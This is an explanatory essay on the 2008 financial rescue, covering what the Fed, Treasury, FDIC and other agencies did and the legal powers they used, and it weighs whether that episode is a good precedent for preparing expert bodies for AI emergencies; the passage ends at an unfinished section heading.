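# The 2008 financial rescue as a precedent for responding to AI emergencies

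## What happened in 2008, and which agencies responded?

In the 2008 financial rescue, governments and central banks used emergency loans, guarantees and share purchases to try to stop the collapse of the American and European banking systems. The crisis began in 2007 with losses on American mortgages to borrowers with weak credit. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Reserve* (2020), ranked it the worst since the Great Depression. At its height, officials, many of them unelected, committed hundreds of billions of dollars within days.

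Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the 2008 financial rescue as a precedent for responding to an AI emergency, meaning an event that AI causes or worsens, that threatens serious harm, and that requires official decisions within hours or days. Technocratic agencies did much of the work in 2008. These are public bodies that have unelected leaders and draw their authority mainly from expertise and a legal mandate. Whether similar bodies should handle an AI emergency depends partly on what these agencies did and how much of the rescue they were responsible for.

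### How a sound firm can fail

A solvent firm, one whose assets are worth more than its debts, can still fail if it lacks liquidity, meaning enough cash to pay what is due now. Suppose a firm owns assets worth 100, mostly long-term loans and mortgage securities, and owes 90 to lenders who can ask for their money back tomorrow. The remaining 10 belongs to its shareholders. If the lenders take fright and demand repayment, the firm has little cash and must sell its assets. Buyers who know it is in a hurry offer 85 for assets that would fetch 100 given time. The firm loses 15 on the sale, which wipes out the shareholders' 10 and leaves it 5 short of what it owes, so it fails.

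The same firm could survive a smaller withdrawal. If lenders withdraw 45, half of what it owes, it must sell assets with a full value of about 53 to raise the money, which leaves 47 of assets against 45 of debt. Once withdrawals pass about 57, the remaining assets no longer cover what the firm owes the lenders who stayed. So even a lender who believes the firm is sound has a reason to leave early if the others seem likely to leave, and a rush of such exits is called a run.

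Runs also spread, because a sale at 85 lowers the value of the same assets on everyone else's books. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge explains in *Guarantor of Last Resort* (2019) that banks forced to sell at fire-sale prices then cut their lending, which shrinks the wider economy.

A central bank can stop the run by lending the firm 90 against its assets. The firm can then repay its frightened lenders and wait until it can sell the assets at 100, and the central bank gets its loan back with interest. A central bank that lends to sound but cash-short institutions when nobody else will is called a lender of last resort. The standard guide is Bagehot's rule, named after the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, which is to lend freely, against good collateral, to solvent banks, at a high rate. Lending freely removes the reason to run, the collateral protects the central bank, and the high rate deters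 firms that could borrow elsewhere. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2008, regularly cited the rule to defend the Fed's actions, although Judge notes that economic historians cannot find that exact formula in Bagehot's *Lombard Street* of 1873.

The rule is hard to apply during a panic because nobody can be sure whether 85 is a panic price or the assets' true value. If the assets really are worth 85, the firm is insolvent, and a loan of 90 only delays its failure and exposes the central bank to a loss of 5. Such a firm needs new capital, which means money from someone prepared to lose it. This situation is common. Judge argues that short-term lenders often run because they have good reason to doubt that their money is safe. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve is designed for liquidity problems, and Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief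 Program (TARP), a $700 billion rescue fund, in 2008 to deal with solvency.

Rescues can also encourage firms to take more risk later. Lenders who expect the government to repay them have little reason to check what a firm does with their money, so the firm can take bigger risks without paying more to borrow. Economists call this moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when others will probably bear the losses. A credible promise never to rescue anyone would remove that incentive, but according to Judge, no government can make one, because once panic sets in, the harm spreads to people who never lent to the firm.

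### From Bear Stearns to the bank guarantees

The first signs of trouble appeared in the United States, where New Century, a company that lent to cash-poor homebuyers, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. The wider panic began on 9 August, when the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities. A month later the Bank of England announced emergency support for Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. Last-resort loans are meant to prevent bank runs, but news of this one helped set off a run, and depositors withdrew £1 billion the next day. *Bankers' Trust*, a history of cooperation among central bankers, describes it as England's largest bank run in a century.

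The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* supplies most of the dates for what followed in 2008:

- 14 March: The Federal Reserve (the Fed) made an emergency loan to Bear Stearns, an investment bank that was running out of cash, by way of JPMorgan Chase.
- 16 March: JPMorgan announced that it would buy Bear Stearns for $2 a share, a price it later raised to $10.
- 7 September: The US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that stood behind much of American mortgage lending.
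- 15 September: Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy.
- 16 September: The Fed lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurer whose credit rating all three major agencies had cut the day before.
- 16 September: A money market fund "broke the buck", which means that its shares, treated by savers as cash, fell below $1.
- 18 September: The Fed added $180 billion to its swap lines, agreements by which one central bank lends its currency to another against that bank's own currency.
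- 19 September: The US Treasury set up a guarantee for money market funds.
- 19 September: Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, called for a government plan to buy troubled assets from financial firms.
- 25 September: Regulators closed Washington Mutual, a large savings bank.
- 29 September: The House of Representatives voted down Paulson's plan.
- 30 September: Ireland guaranteed the deposits of its six largest banks.
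- 3 October: The House passed a revised version, which created TARP.
- 8 October: The Fed, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and several other central banks cut interest rates together.
- 8 October: The British government offered to put capital directly into its banks, a model that the US and others quickly copied, as Neville reported in *Rescue remedy*.
- 13 October: The Fed removed the limits on its swap lines with the European, British and Swiss central banks.
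- 14 October: The US Treasury announced a plan to put $250 billion of capital into banks, and nine large banks agreed to take part.
- 14 October: The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, guaranteed banks' senior debt, the debt that ranks first for repayment.

The guarantee of 14 October also covered deposits in accounts that paid no interest, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Plan to Invest in Banks Fails to Convince Investors Yet* (2008). Paulson, Bernanke and Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, put their names to the package in the *Joint Statement by Treasury, Federal Reserve, and FDIC* (2008). Bernanke and Bair led independent agencies, while Paulson was a cabinet member whom the president could dismiss at any time.

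### How independent the responders were

An agency is independent to the extent that its leaders, budget or decisions are protected from direct control by elected politicians. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) describes agencies with strong protection in one respect and little in another, and the same was true of the six main agencies that responded in 2008.

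| Agency | Who chose its leaders | Who could remove them | Where its money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | The president, with Senate confirmation | The president, only "for cause" | Interest on the securities it owned |
| FDIC | The president, with Senate confirmation | The president, apparently only for cause | Insurance premiums from banks |
| US Treasury | The president, with Senate confirmation | The president, at will | Funds voted by Congress |
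| Bank of England | The Crown, on the government's advice | The Bank, with the finance minister's consent, on narrow grounds such as unfitness | Interest-free deposits that banks had to keep with it, and its own banking business |
| UK Treasury | The prime minister | The prime minister, at will | Funds voted by Parliament |
| European Central Bank | The governments of the euro countries, jointly | The European Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or incapacity | Capital from national central banks, and its own operations |

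"For cause" means something like malfeasance or neglect of duty, not a disagreement over policy. Fed governors also serve staggered 14-year terms, and the boards of the Fed's regional banks choose those banks' presidents, subject to the governors' approval. The San Francisco Fed counts this as a further protection because politicians do not pick the boards. The FDIC's position was less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2014) says only that the heads of most financial regulators "appear" to have for-cause protection, since the statutes do not always mention it. One of the FDIC's five board seats belonged to the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator who lacked that protection. The gap has since widened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the protection of Fed governors, and Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent*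 reports that on the same day the Court let presidents dismiss members of other independent agencies.

During the crisis, the powers each agency could use alone mattered more than who had appointed its leaders. The Fed had the most freedom to act. Under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, its governors could authorise loans beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and they did not need the Treasury Secretary's approval until the law changed in 2010 (St. Louis Fed, *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained*, 2021). Until that year, Congress's audit office also could not examine the Fed's work as lender of last resort. The FDIC could take over a failed bank and pay its insured depositors on its own, but it needed the agreement of the Fed and the Treasury Secretary to guarantee the whole banking system. The US Treasury could commit little money without Congress.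 The important exception was the Exchange Stabilization Fund, created in 1934 to steady the dollar, which backed the guarantee of money market funds.

The Bank of England had less freedom than the US Federal Reserve. It set interest rates by itself, but it supported Northern Rock only after the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the elected politician who runs the UK Treasury, had authorised it. The Chancellor and the rest of the government decided whether to put public capital into banks, and they answered to Parliament for the money. The European Central Bank could set rates and lend to banks across the euro area without asking any government, but it could not recapitalise a bank or guarantee its debts. National governments made those decisions, as Ireland's did.

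"Independent technocratic agencies" is therefore a good description of the Fed and the European Central Bank and a fair one of the FDIC. It fits the Bank of England's interest-rate decisions better than its rescue of Northern Rock. It does not fit the two treasuries, although both employed many experts, or TARP, which needed a vote of Congress and was voted down the first time. But by the Congressional Research Service's count, Fed credit under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, slightly more than TARP, and was lent without a vote. The Fed expected to recover its loans, while Congress was approving money that could absorb losses.

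Economists who favour independent central banks usually base their argument on incentives rather than on experts making wiser choices. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026) explains, officials who need not worry about the next election are more willing to raise interest rates now to lower inflation later. It finds the benefits of independence less clear for bank regulation, which involves political trade-offs. The Fed's decisions about which firms receive emergency loans probably have more in common with regulation than with setting interest rates.

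### The precedent claim

*Breaking the deadlock* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, looks to past crises for lessons on governing AI and makes the fullest recent case for learning from 2008. The strongest version of that case that the evidence supports has three premises.

1. The expertise was already in place. Central banks and deposit insurers employed people who had spent their careers on bank failures, and Bernanke had published research in 1983 on how such failures deepened the Great Depression. Chatham House adds that officials in different countries understood how financial contagion works and had a common language for it, which made for a quick diagnosis.

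2. The legal authority was already in place. Section 13(3) dated from 1932, and the Fed had not used it to lend to a nonbank since 1936. Nobody had to draft a law in September 2008 before AIG could have its loan.

3. Expertise and authority together made speed possible. AIG's loan came one day after the cuts to its credit rating, and the guarantee for money market funds came three days after the first fund broke the buck. Where the authority was missing, the response was slower: TARP took two weeks to get from Paulson's request to passage in the House, and the Treasury announced its plan to invest in banks eleven days after that.

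If the premises hold, governments should build expert bodies for AI and give them legal powers before an emergency, because there will be no time once one begins. Chatham House recommends investing in AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models, and in agreements that governments can activate at short notice. It cites COVID-19 as the opposite case, in which the World Health Organization lacked enforcement powers and countries improvised. Nathan Barnard, who has studied bank regulation for its lessons on AI, went further on a podcast, suggesting institutions built like central banks, with technical staff and independence from government. He cautioned that they might not cope if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly and uncontrollably.

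The first premise needs qualifying because officials can know how runs work without knowing which firms are insolvent, and Judge stresses how long it takes them to find out where the losses lie. The contrast with TARP only partly supports the third premise, which is a causal claim. Paulson was asking for money that might never be repaid, and a legislature would probably hesitate over that however well prepared the experts were. These events support Barnard's addition of independence less than they support the premises, since the guarantee for money market funds took three days and came from a department whose head the president could dismiss at will.

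## How did the agencies act within days?

The case for treating 2008 as a precedent depends on whether officials had the expertise and powers they needed before the panic began. Five interventions from that autumn are a fair test, because each shows what officials already had and what they invented under pressure. One involved commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to investors to cover everyday costs such as wages.

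| Intervention | What set it off | Time to a decision | Who decided | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG loan, 16 September | Cuts to AIG's credit rating | About a day | The Fed's governors, with the Treasury's support | $85 billion |
| Money market guarantee, 19 September | A fund broke the buck | Three days | The Treasury Secretary, with the president's approval | $50 billion, behind $3.2 trillion of fund assets |
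| Commercial paper facility, 7 October | Companies could borrow for only a few days at a time | About three weeks | The Fed's governors | About $350 billion at its peak |
| Dollar swap lines, from December 2007 | Foreign banks ran short of dollars | Four months for the first lines, three days for the expansion after Lehman | The Fed and its partner central banks | Nearly $600 billion at their peak |
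| UK bank recapitalisation, 8 October | Royal Bank of Scotland was about to run out of cash | One night, after earlier preparation | The Chancellor and the prime minister | £50 billion of capital, plus loans and guarantees |

### The AIG loan

AIG ran short of cash because it had sold other financial firms protection against losses on mortgage securities and other debts. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if its own credit rating fell, and Congress's audit office found that the rating cuts of September 2008 led those firms to demand it (GAO 2009). AIG had hoped to raise money by selling businesses, but *CFO* reported that the downgrade on Monday night made it unlikely that AIG could complete the sales in time.

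Officials feared that an AIG bankruptcy would do more damage than Lehman's. Phillip Swagel, the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, wrote in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that AIG insured retirement plans and guaranteed bank loans, and that the money markets were even more exposed to AIG than to Lehman. Only the Fed could supply enough money immediately.

The Fed announced the loan at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, according to Insurance Journal (2008). Under the Federal Reserve's (2008) published terms, AIG could borrow up to $85 billion over two years at an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above Libor, a benchmark for what banks charge one another. AIG pledged all its assets as collateral. The government received a 79.9 percent stake in AIG and a veto over dividends.

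The full contract came six days later, on 22 September. Sjostrom (2008), in *AIG/NY Fed Credit Agreement*, quoted its fees as 2 percent of the facility at the start ($1.7 billion) and 8.5 percent a year on whatever AIG left undrawn, or $850 million a year for every $10 billion it did not borrow. A large shareholder later sued over the terms.

The Fed already had the legal power to lend, staff in New York who dealt with collateral every day, and the ability to create dollars by crediting an account. But it did not supervise AIG, and it had about a day to judge a group of more than 200 companies in over 130 countries. The government restructured the original deal in November 2008 and again in March 2009, and used TARP money to replace some of the Fed's lending, because AIG needed capital as well as cash.

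More warning might have helped. Moore reported for Federal News Network that GAO's lessons from the rescue included looking for private solutions sooner and treating collateral disputes as a sign that a firm is in trouble.

### The money market guarantee

The Reserve Primary Fund held $65 billion, of which $785 million, little more than 1 percent, was in Lehman's commercial paper. On 16 September the fund broke the buck, valuing its shares at 97 cents instead of the usual $1. Other funds had slipped below $1 before, but their parent companies had almost always made up the difference, and nobody did so for Reserve Primary. In *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds*, McNamara (2016) reported that investors withdrew roughly $300 billion within a week from funds that held mainly private companies' debt, although many of those funds had lent Lehman little or nothing.

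On 17 September Paulson gave Treasury staff three principles, which Swagel recorded: any policy should be easy for markets to understand, action should be overwhelming, and Congress should explicitly endorse it. Staff worked late into that night on calls with the Fed, then consulted the fund industry and announced the guarantee on Friday morning, before the markets opened.

The guarantee followed the first two principles but not the third. According to McNamara, the Treasury doubted that Congress would approve such a scheme in time and saw the Exchange Stabilization Fund as the only tool available. The fund held about $50 billion, or 1.6 cents for each dollar of assets the guarantee eventually covered. The New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs* records that the designers thought this would be enough because they were trying to stop a run and expected losses to be small once it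 ended.

They also discouraged claims by requiring any fund that took the Treasury's money to close, which gave parent companies a strong reason to rescue their own funds. If a fund held $100 million of investors' money and its assets sold for $90 million, investors would receive the $90 million first, and the Treasury would then add the missing $10 million. The initial fee was low, at 0.01 or 0.015 percent of assets for three months, because the Treasury wanted even strong funds to join so that membership would carry no stigma.

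The Treasury's first design for the guarantee covered any shares that investors owned when a fund broke the buck, including shares they bought after the announcement. Bank customers with more money than deposit insurance covered could have moved it into the funds, which would have started a run on the banks. FDIC officials noticed this and insisted on a cut-off, so the guarantee covered only holdings as of 19 September. The existing Treasury fund supplied the money, but the Treasury had to design the insurance scheme in a few days and needed the FDIC's knowledge of bank runs to get it right. The scheme began operating ten days after the announcement.

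### Lending against commercial paper

Money market funds were among the main buyers of commercial paper, so the run on the funds became a problem for ordinary companies. Swagel reported that the overnight rate on asset-backed paper rose from 2.4 to 5.7 percent between 12 and 17 September. Sales of paper with a term of 80 days or more fell from $13.7 billion on one Friday to $2.4 billion the next. Companies told the Treasury that they might be unable to pay their staff.

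On 19 September, the day of the Treasury's guarantee, the Fed offered loans to banks that would buy asset-backed paper from the funds. The loans helped the funds raise cash but did not give companies a dependable buyer for new paper. After Congress approved TARP on 3 October, outstanding commercial paper fell by a further $160 billion, or nearly 10 percent. Financial firms were selling nearly 90 percent of their paper for terms of one to four days, so they had to find new lenders several times a week.

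The Fed announced a more direct remedy on 7 October. It set up a separate company and lent it money to buy new three-month commercial paper from American issuers with high credit ratings. When the Fed revived the scheme in 2020, it charged issuers a fee and a rate two percentage points above a market benchmark, and capped how much each could sell. The Congressional Research Service describes the 2008 and 2020 versions as very similar.

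Experienced people ran the facility, although its form was new. According to the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2019), Patricia Mosser oversaw many of the crisis facilities as a senior manager on the New York Fed's market desk, which trades securities to carry out monetary policy. But the desk did not normally buy companies' debt, and the Fed hired an asset manager, PIMCO, to help. The Fed had previously lent to nonfinancial companies under Section 13(3) only between 1932 and 1936, when it made 123 loans totaling $1.5 million. The facility opened on 27 October, twenty days after the Fed announced it. Setting up a new way to lend took the Fed much longer than making one large loan to AIG.

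### The dollar swap lines

Many European banks had bought American mortgage securities with short-term dollar loans. When lenders stopped renewing those loans in 2007, the banks needed dollars, which their own central banks could not create.

A swap line solves this problem. Suppose that a euro costs $1.40 and the European Central Bank (ECB) needs $14 billion. It credits the Fed with €10 billion, and the Fed credits it with $14 billion in newly created money. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay, so the Fed has to trust only the ECB and doesn't have to judge the banks itself. On an agreed date the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, even if the euro's value has changed, and the ECB pays interest.

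The first swap lines took months to arrange. According to *Bankers' Trust*, Bernanke told the Fed's interest-rate committee in September 2007 that he and Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, had come up with a plan to auction dollars on both sides of the Atlantic. The Fed announced lines with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank on 12 December 2007 (GAO, 2011). Because that arrangement was already working, the Fed could add Japan, Britain and Canada on 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman failed. By the end of October it had lines with fourteen central banks. The largest single swap, with the ECB that month, was $171 billion.

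Ten of the central banks could draw dollars without further approval. Those of Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea needed approval for each draw and could take no more than $5 billion at a time. The Fed turned down requests from at least seven others, including those of India, Iceland and Chile.

*Bankers' Trust* attributes much of the speed to personal trust. Bernanke and Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, had shared a suite of offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, and governors met regularly at private dinners in Basel. They often agreed on a swap by telephone before seeking their own institutions' approval. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with central bankers, who may overrate the importance of their friendships. By the book's own account, American banks' exposure to a country was also a key predictor of whether it received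 a swap line. But exposure does not explain every choice, because American banks had more at stake in India than in several countries that the Fed helped. Personal contacts probably saved time for the governors who had them, but they also left others with less chance of help for reasons that had little to do with need.

### The British bank recapitalisation

On Tuesday 7 October, shares in Royal Bank of Scotland, then one of the largest banks in the world, collapsed. Its chairman told Alistair Darling, the Chancellor, that the bank would run out of money within hours. The Bank of England kept it open with emergency loans, which the public did not learn about for more than a year. Before the markets opened on Wednesday, Darling and the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced a plan for the whole banking system.

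The plan had three parts, each for a different problem. The government offered up to £50 billion of capital to absorb losses, and a guarantee on about £250 billion of new bank debt so that banks could borrow for longer than a few days. The Bank of England made at least £200 billion available in short-term loans. Eight large institutions agreed to raise more capital, turning to the government if they could not raise it privately. On 13 October the government said it would put £37 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland, HBOS and Lloyds TSB, with limits on dividends and executive pay.

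Officials had been working on the plan before the chairman's call, and in April the Bank of England had opened a scheme that let banks swap mortgage securities for government bonds. Officials still had to settle the terms of the capital with the banks over a few days and nights. Darling and Brown could act faster than Paulson because of their position in the legislature, not because of expertise or independence. Their government had a majority in the House of Commons and could expect Parliament to vote the money, whereas Paulson had to bargain with a Congress controlled by the other party.

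### The "Break the Glass" memo

The US Treasury had also prepared for a crisis. When Paulson arrived in the summer of 2006, he told staff to get ready for a shock to the financial system. They considered terrorist attacks, power cuts, a government default and large losses at hedge funds. Paulson also revived a working group, created after the stock market crash of 1987, in which the heads of the Treasury, the Fed and two market regulators met regularly.

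The most specific planning followed the rescue of Bear Stearns. Swagel and Neel Kashkari, another Treasury official, wrote a memo on what the government could do if banks ran short of capital, and revised it more than a dozen times in March and April 2008 after discussions with the Fed. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes Paulson taking both authors to Bernanke's office that April to discuss it. They proposed a fund of $500 billion and listed four ways to use it:

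- Buy the banks' troubled mortgage assets.
- Insure those assets against loss.
- Buy shares in the banks.
- Refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

Paulson preferred to buy assets, partly because he disliked government ownership of banks, and in September he asked Congress to fund that plan. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked at the Treasury during the crisis, explain in *Recapitalizing the Banking System* why it changed. The banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and advisers expected that even test auctions could not start until December. Putting capital into banks also made better use of the money, since each dollar could support $8 to $12 of lending. The Treasury therefore turned to buying shares, the memo's third option, and wrote the terms between 9 and 13 October. Insurance came later, for some assets of Citigroup and Bank of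 America.

The memo gave officials a list of options and a rough idea of the cost, but the practical work still had to be done. Paulson had favoured asset purchases since the spring, yet the Treasury had no auction ready in October.

The memo stayed private for political reasons. All four options needed new legislation, and Swagel saw no chance that Congress would create such a fund while the economy was still growing. To get it through, Paulson and Bernanke would have had to declare that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late. Jester and colleagues add that officials feared a refusal from Congress might set off the collapse.

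Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for work on the dangers of AI, complained during the crisis that governments had published no plan for a financial collapse. He argued that if officials say nothing, investors will guess which firms the government would save and take risks accordingly. A published plan would reduce the uncertainty and let people object in time, for example by demanding that the government break up firms too large to fail. Yudkowsky saw that Congress might reject an honest plan, and suggested that the Fed's governors should at least spend a week each year privately working through the worst cases.

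Yudkowsky was wrong if he thought that no planning had taken place, but the memo only partly answers his criticism. It dealt with a banking system short of capital but did not settle which firms to save, and by Swagel's account the Treasury had not foreseen the run on money market funds. Yudkowsky's case for publishing a plan is harder to accept as it stands, because he wanted one that people would believe, and the Treasury could not credibly promise $500 billion that Congress had not approved. The Fed did not have that excuse. It could already lend to nonbanks, and it could have rehearsed the failure of a large insurer without anyone's approval. GAO's later advice was close to Yudkowsky's: officials should run stress tests to see how the system would respond if the government acted or did nothing.

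### Where the experts were wrong

On 16 September, the day of the AIG loan, the Fed's interest-rate committee met and left its main rate at 2 percent. James Bullard, who led the St. Louis Fed, wanted time to assess the effect of Lehman's bankruptcy, "if any". Several colleagues were more worried about inflation. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed favoured a quarter-point cut because he expected firms to shed debt quickly.

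The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib, considers the decision a grave error. Unemployment had already risen from 4.4 to 6.1 percent, and since the 1940s it had never risen by more than 0.8 points without a recession. The committee had some reason for caution, because consumer prices had been rising at about 6¼ percent a year and rate changes usually take months to affect the economy. Sumner replies that bond investors already expected inflation to fall sharply. His argument is stronger, and the Fed cut the rate by half a point three weeks later. A quarter-point cut would not have stopped that week's run, but the committee had misjudged where the economy was heading, which its members were supposed to be experts on. Sumner concedes that most economists agreed with the committee at the time.

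The Treasury made similar mistakes. Swagel recalls that 15 September felt like a good day there, because the government had let a failing firm go bankrupt. Officials did not foresee how foreign investors would react. In February they had estimated from their models that unemployment would be 5.5 to 6 percent by the end of the year, or 6.5 percent or more if the financial trouble got worse than expected. Unemployment reached 7.2 percent in December.

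The supervision of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was worse. In July 2008 their regulator said that both had adequate capital. Paulson asked for a second opinion, and in August, after a few weeks of work, a team from the investment bank Morgan Stanley concluded that both were deeply insolvent. It still took time to persuade the regulator's examiners, who had had access to the two companies for years.

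### What officials can prepare

Much of the speed came from things a government can set up years ahead, such as a central bank's power to create money, trading desks, lawyers who know the statute, and systems for holding collateral. The swap lines give a rough measure of how much time preparation saves. Central banks took four months to arrange the first ones and three days to expand them after Lehman failed, because the agreements and auctions were already working. Officials can also build contacts with their counterparts abroad, as long as help does not depend on friendship.

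The agencies were less prepared for trouble outside the banks. The tools that *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis* (Liang and Metrick, 2018) lists for the FDIC and the Fed were mostly meant for banks. Officials had to improvise most with AIG, the money market funds and the companies that sold commercial paper, which were all outside the banking system. An agency that prepares only for the firms it already oversees may have little ready when trouble starts somewhere else.

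A plan can save time even if it picks the wrong option, as the "Break the Glass" memo did, but only if officials have the authority to carry it out. Diagnosing the problem is harder to prepare for. The Fed could lend to AIG within a day, but needed longer to find out how much capital the company lacked, and it offered a loan because that was what it had the power to do. Better data would have helped. But the examiners at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the data and still reached the wrong conclusions, so an agency also needs someone outside it to check its conclusions before the emergency.

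## What legal authority did they use, and how far did they stretch it?

A government agency may do only what a law permits, so officials in 2008 had to find a statute for every rescue. They had few to choose from. The president could temporarily close the banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, could halt trading. But no agency could put capital into a struggling bank until Congress passed TARP in October. Officials therefore applied older powers to problems that earlier lawmakers had not foreseen. *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018) defends these uses as new but lawful. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt were the chief lawyers of the Fed, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, so they are judging their own advice.

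Ranked by how far each use departed from the law's original purpose, with the largest departure first, the main powers were:

| Rank | Power | Original purpose | Use in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange Stabilization Fund (1934) | Steadying the dollar against other currencies | Guaranteeing American money market funds |
| 2 | The FDIC's systemic risk exception (1991) | Spending more than the minimum on a failing bank whose collapse would endanger others | Guaranteeing new debt across the banking system |
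| 3 | Section 13(3) (1932), taking shares | Lending to borrowers who could not get bank credit | Taking 79.9 percent of AIG as part of the price of a loan |
| 4 | Section 13(3), funding asset purchases | The same | Paying for mortgage assets linked to Bear Stearns and AIG |
| 5 | UK Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act (2001), Part 2 | Freezing the money of foreigners who harm Britain's economy or threaten its people | Freezing the assets of a failed Icelandic bank |
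| 6 | Section 13(3), lending against collateral | Lending to borrowers who could not get bank credit | Lending to Bear Stearns, AIG and securities dealers |

### Section 13(3) as it stood in 2008

The Fed's ordinary loans go only to banks, and federal law limits how much of that money a bank can pass to its affiliates. To lend to an investment bank or an insurer, the Fed needed Section 13(3). In 2008 the clause covered any individual, partnership or corporation, on these conditions:

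- Circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent".
- At least five of the Fed's seven governors had to approve.
- The regional Reserve Bank making the loan had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.
- The loan had to be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction of" that Reserve Bank. An endorsement is a third party's promise to pay if the borrower does not.
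- The interest rate had to be set "with a view of accommodating commerce and business".

The borrowers of the 1930s included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. The original law required both an endorsement and collateral, but in 1935 Congress made either one enough. Until 1991 the Fed could accept only debts with an agricultural, industrial or commercial purpose, which shut out securities firms. Congress removed that restriction in response to the 1987 stock market crash, so an emergency loan to Bear Stearns was close to what lawmakers intended in 1991, though not in 1932.

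The Fed had still been reluctant to use the power. When New York City ran out of money in 1975, some people called on the Fed to lend to it under the dormant clause. Volcker (2008), who chaired the Fed from 1979 to 1987, recalled in a speech that the Fed resisted because it did not want to set a precedent for bailing out a large but irresponsible borrower. The city suspended payments on its short-term debt, and after a political fight the federal government offered limited help with strict conditions.

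In March 2008 the Fed almost lacked the votes to rescue Bear Stearns. The board had two vacancies, and one governor was travelling and out of reach, leaving four. The Fed's lawyers relied on a provision that Congress had added after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed fewer than five governors to approve a loan unanimously if the others were unavailable and the need was immediate. All four voted yes.

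The Fed more loosely interpreted another condition, which required evidence that the borrower could not get credit elsewhere. For facilities that served whole markets, such as the one for commercial paper, Alvarez and colleagues describe officials relying on signs that credit was becoming scarce across the market, including rising interest rates and falling volumes. Hundreds of firms borrowed from these facilities, and checking each one would have been too slow.

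### How a loan could buy mortgage securities

The clause set no minimum amount of collateral and required only that the Reserve Bank be satisfied with it. An earlier version would have given the same power to another agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, and required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured, but those words do not appear in Section 13(3).

Alvarez and colleagues argue that the Fed could not lawfully make a loan on which it expected a loss. If a lender lends $100 and expects $80 back, the other $20 is a gift, and Congress had authorised only loans. On their reading, the New York Fed had to reasonably believe it would be repaid in full with interest.

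JPMorgan did not want to take on about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's mortgage assets when it bought the firm. The Fed had no clear power to buy them, so it arranged a loan that had much the same effect:

1. The New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane LLC, and controlled it.
2. The New York Fed lent the company $28.8 billion. JPMorgan lent it a further $1 billion and agreed to wait for repayment until the Fed had received everything it was owed.
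3. The company used the money to buy the assets, which then served as collateral for the Fed's loan.
4. As the company sold the assets, it repaid the Fed and then JPMorgan. The Fed was also entitled to a share of any money left over.

Officials used the same design twice for AIG.

| Company | What it bought | Fed loan | Money that took losses first | Share of total funding that took losses first |
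|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiden Lane | Bear Stearns's mortgage assets | $28.8 billion | $1 billion from JPMorgan | 3.4% |
| Maiden Lane II | AIG's mortgage securities | $19.5 billion | $1 billion from AIG | 4.9% |
| Maiden Lane III | Securities that AIG had insured for other firms | $24.3 billion | $5 billion from AIG | 17.1% |

Leaving interest aside, if the first company had sold its assets for $29 billion, JPMorgan would have lost $0.8 billion and the Fed nothing. At $25 billion, JPMorgan would have lost its whole $1 billion and the Fed $3.8 billion. The Fed could not have asked JPMorgan to cover the Fed's loss. It considered itself secured because it believed the assets would bring in enough to repay the loan, and because a central bank can wait years for prices to recover.

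The arrangement fitted the wording of Section 13(3), because a company had borrowed money and pledged collateral, but the Fed had taken on most of the risk of owning the securities. Volcker objected to this in a speech in April 2008, five months before the AIG loan. He called the Bear Stearns deal "in substance a direct transfer" of doubtful mortgage securities to the Fed, and said the Fed had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". The Congressional Research Service later concluded that the limits in Section 13(3) had been less restrictive than they appeared, because the Fed could buy assets through companies it controlled.

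Alvarez and colleagues reply that separate companies let the Fed decide when to sell, publish weekly reports on the assets and have outside accountants audit them. Those are good reasons to hold assets in a separate company, but they do not show that a power to lend includes a power to buy. Only days before the sale, the Fed had also judged a loan by its substance rather than its form, and by that reasoning Maiden Lane was a purchase. The Fed made its overnight loan to Bear Stearns on 14 March through JPMorgan's bank, and ordinary loans to banks do not need Section 13(3). The governors invoked the clause anyway, because all the collateral belonged to Bear Stearns and JPMorgan's bank would owe nothing if the collateral fell short.

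The commercial paper facility required an even looser reading, because much of the paper had no collateral behind it. Officials first hoped that private investors would agree to absorb losses, but the investors were too frightened. The Fed's lawyers then reasoned that an endorsement is a kind of insurance, since the endorser pays if the borrower doesn't. The Fed charged companies that sold unsecured paper an extra fee and pooled the fees to cover defaults. The fees matched the losses officials expected, so the Fed would still have lost money if defaults had been unexpectedly high.

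### The dollar fund and the bank guarantee

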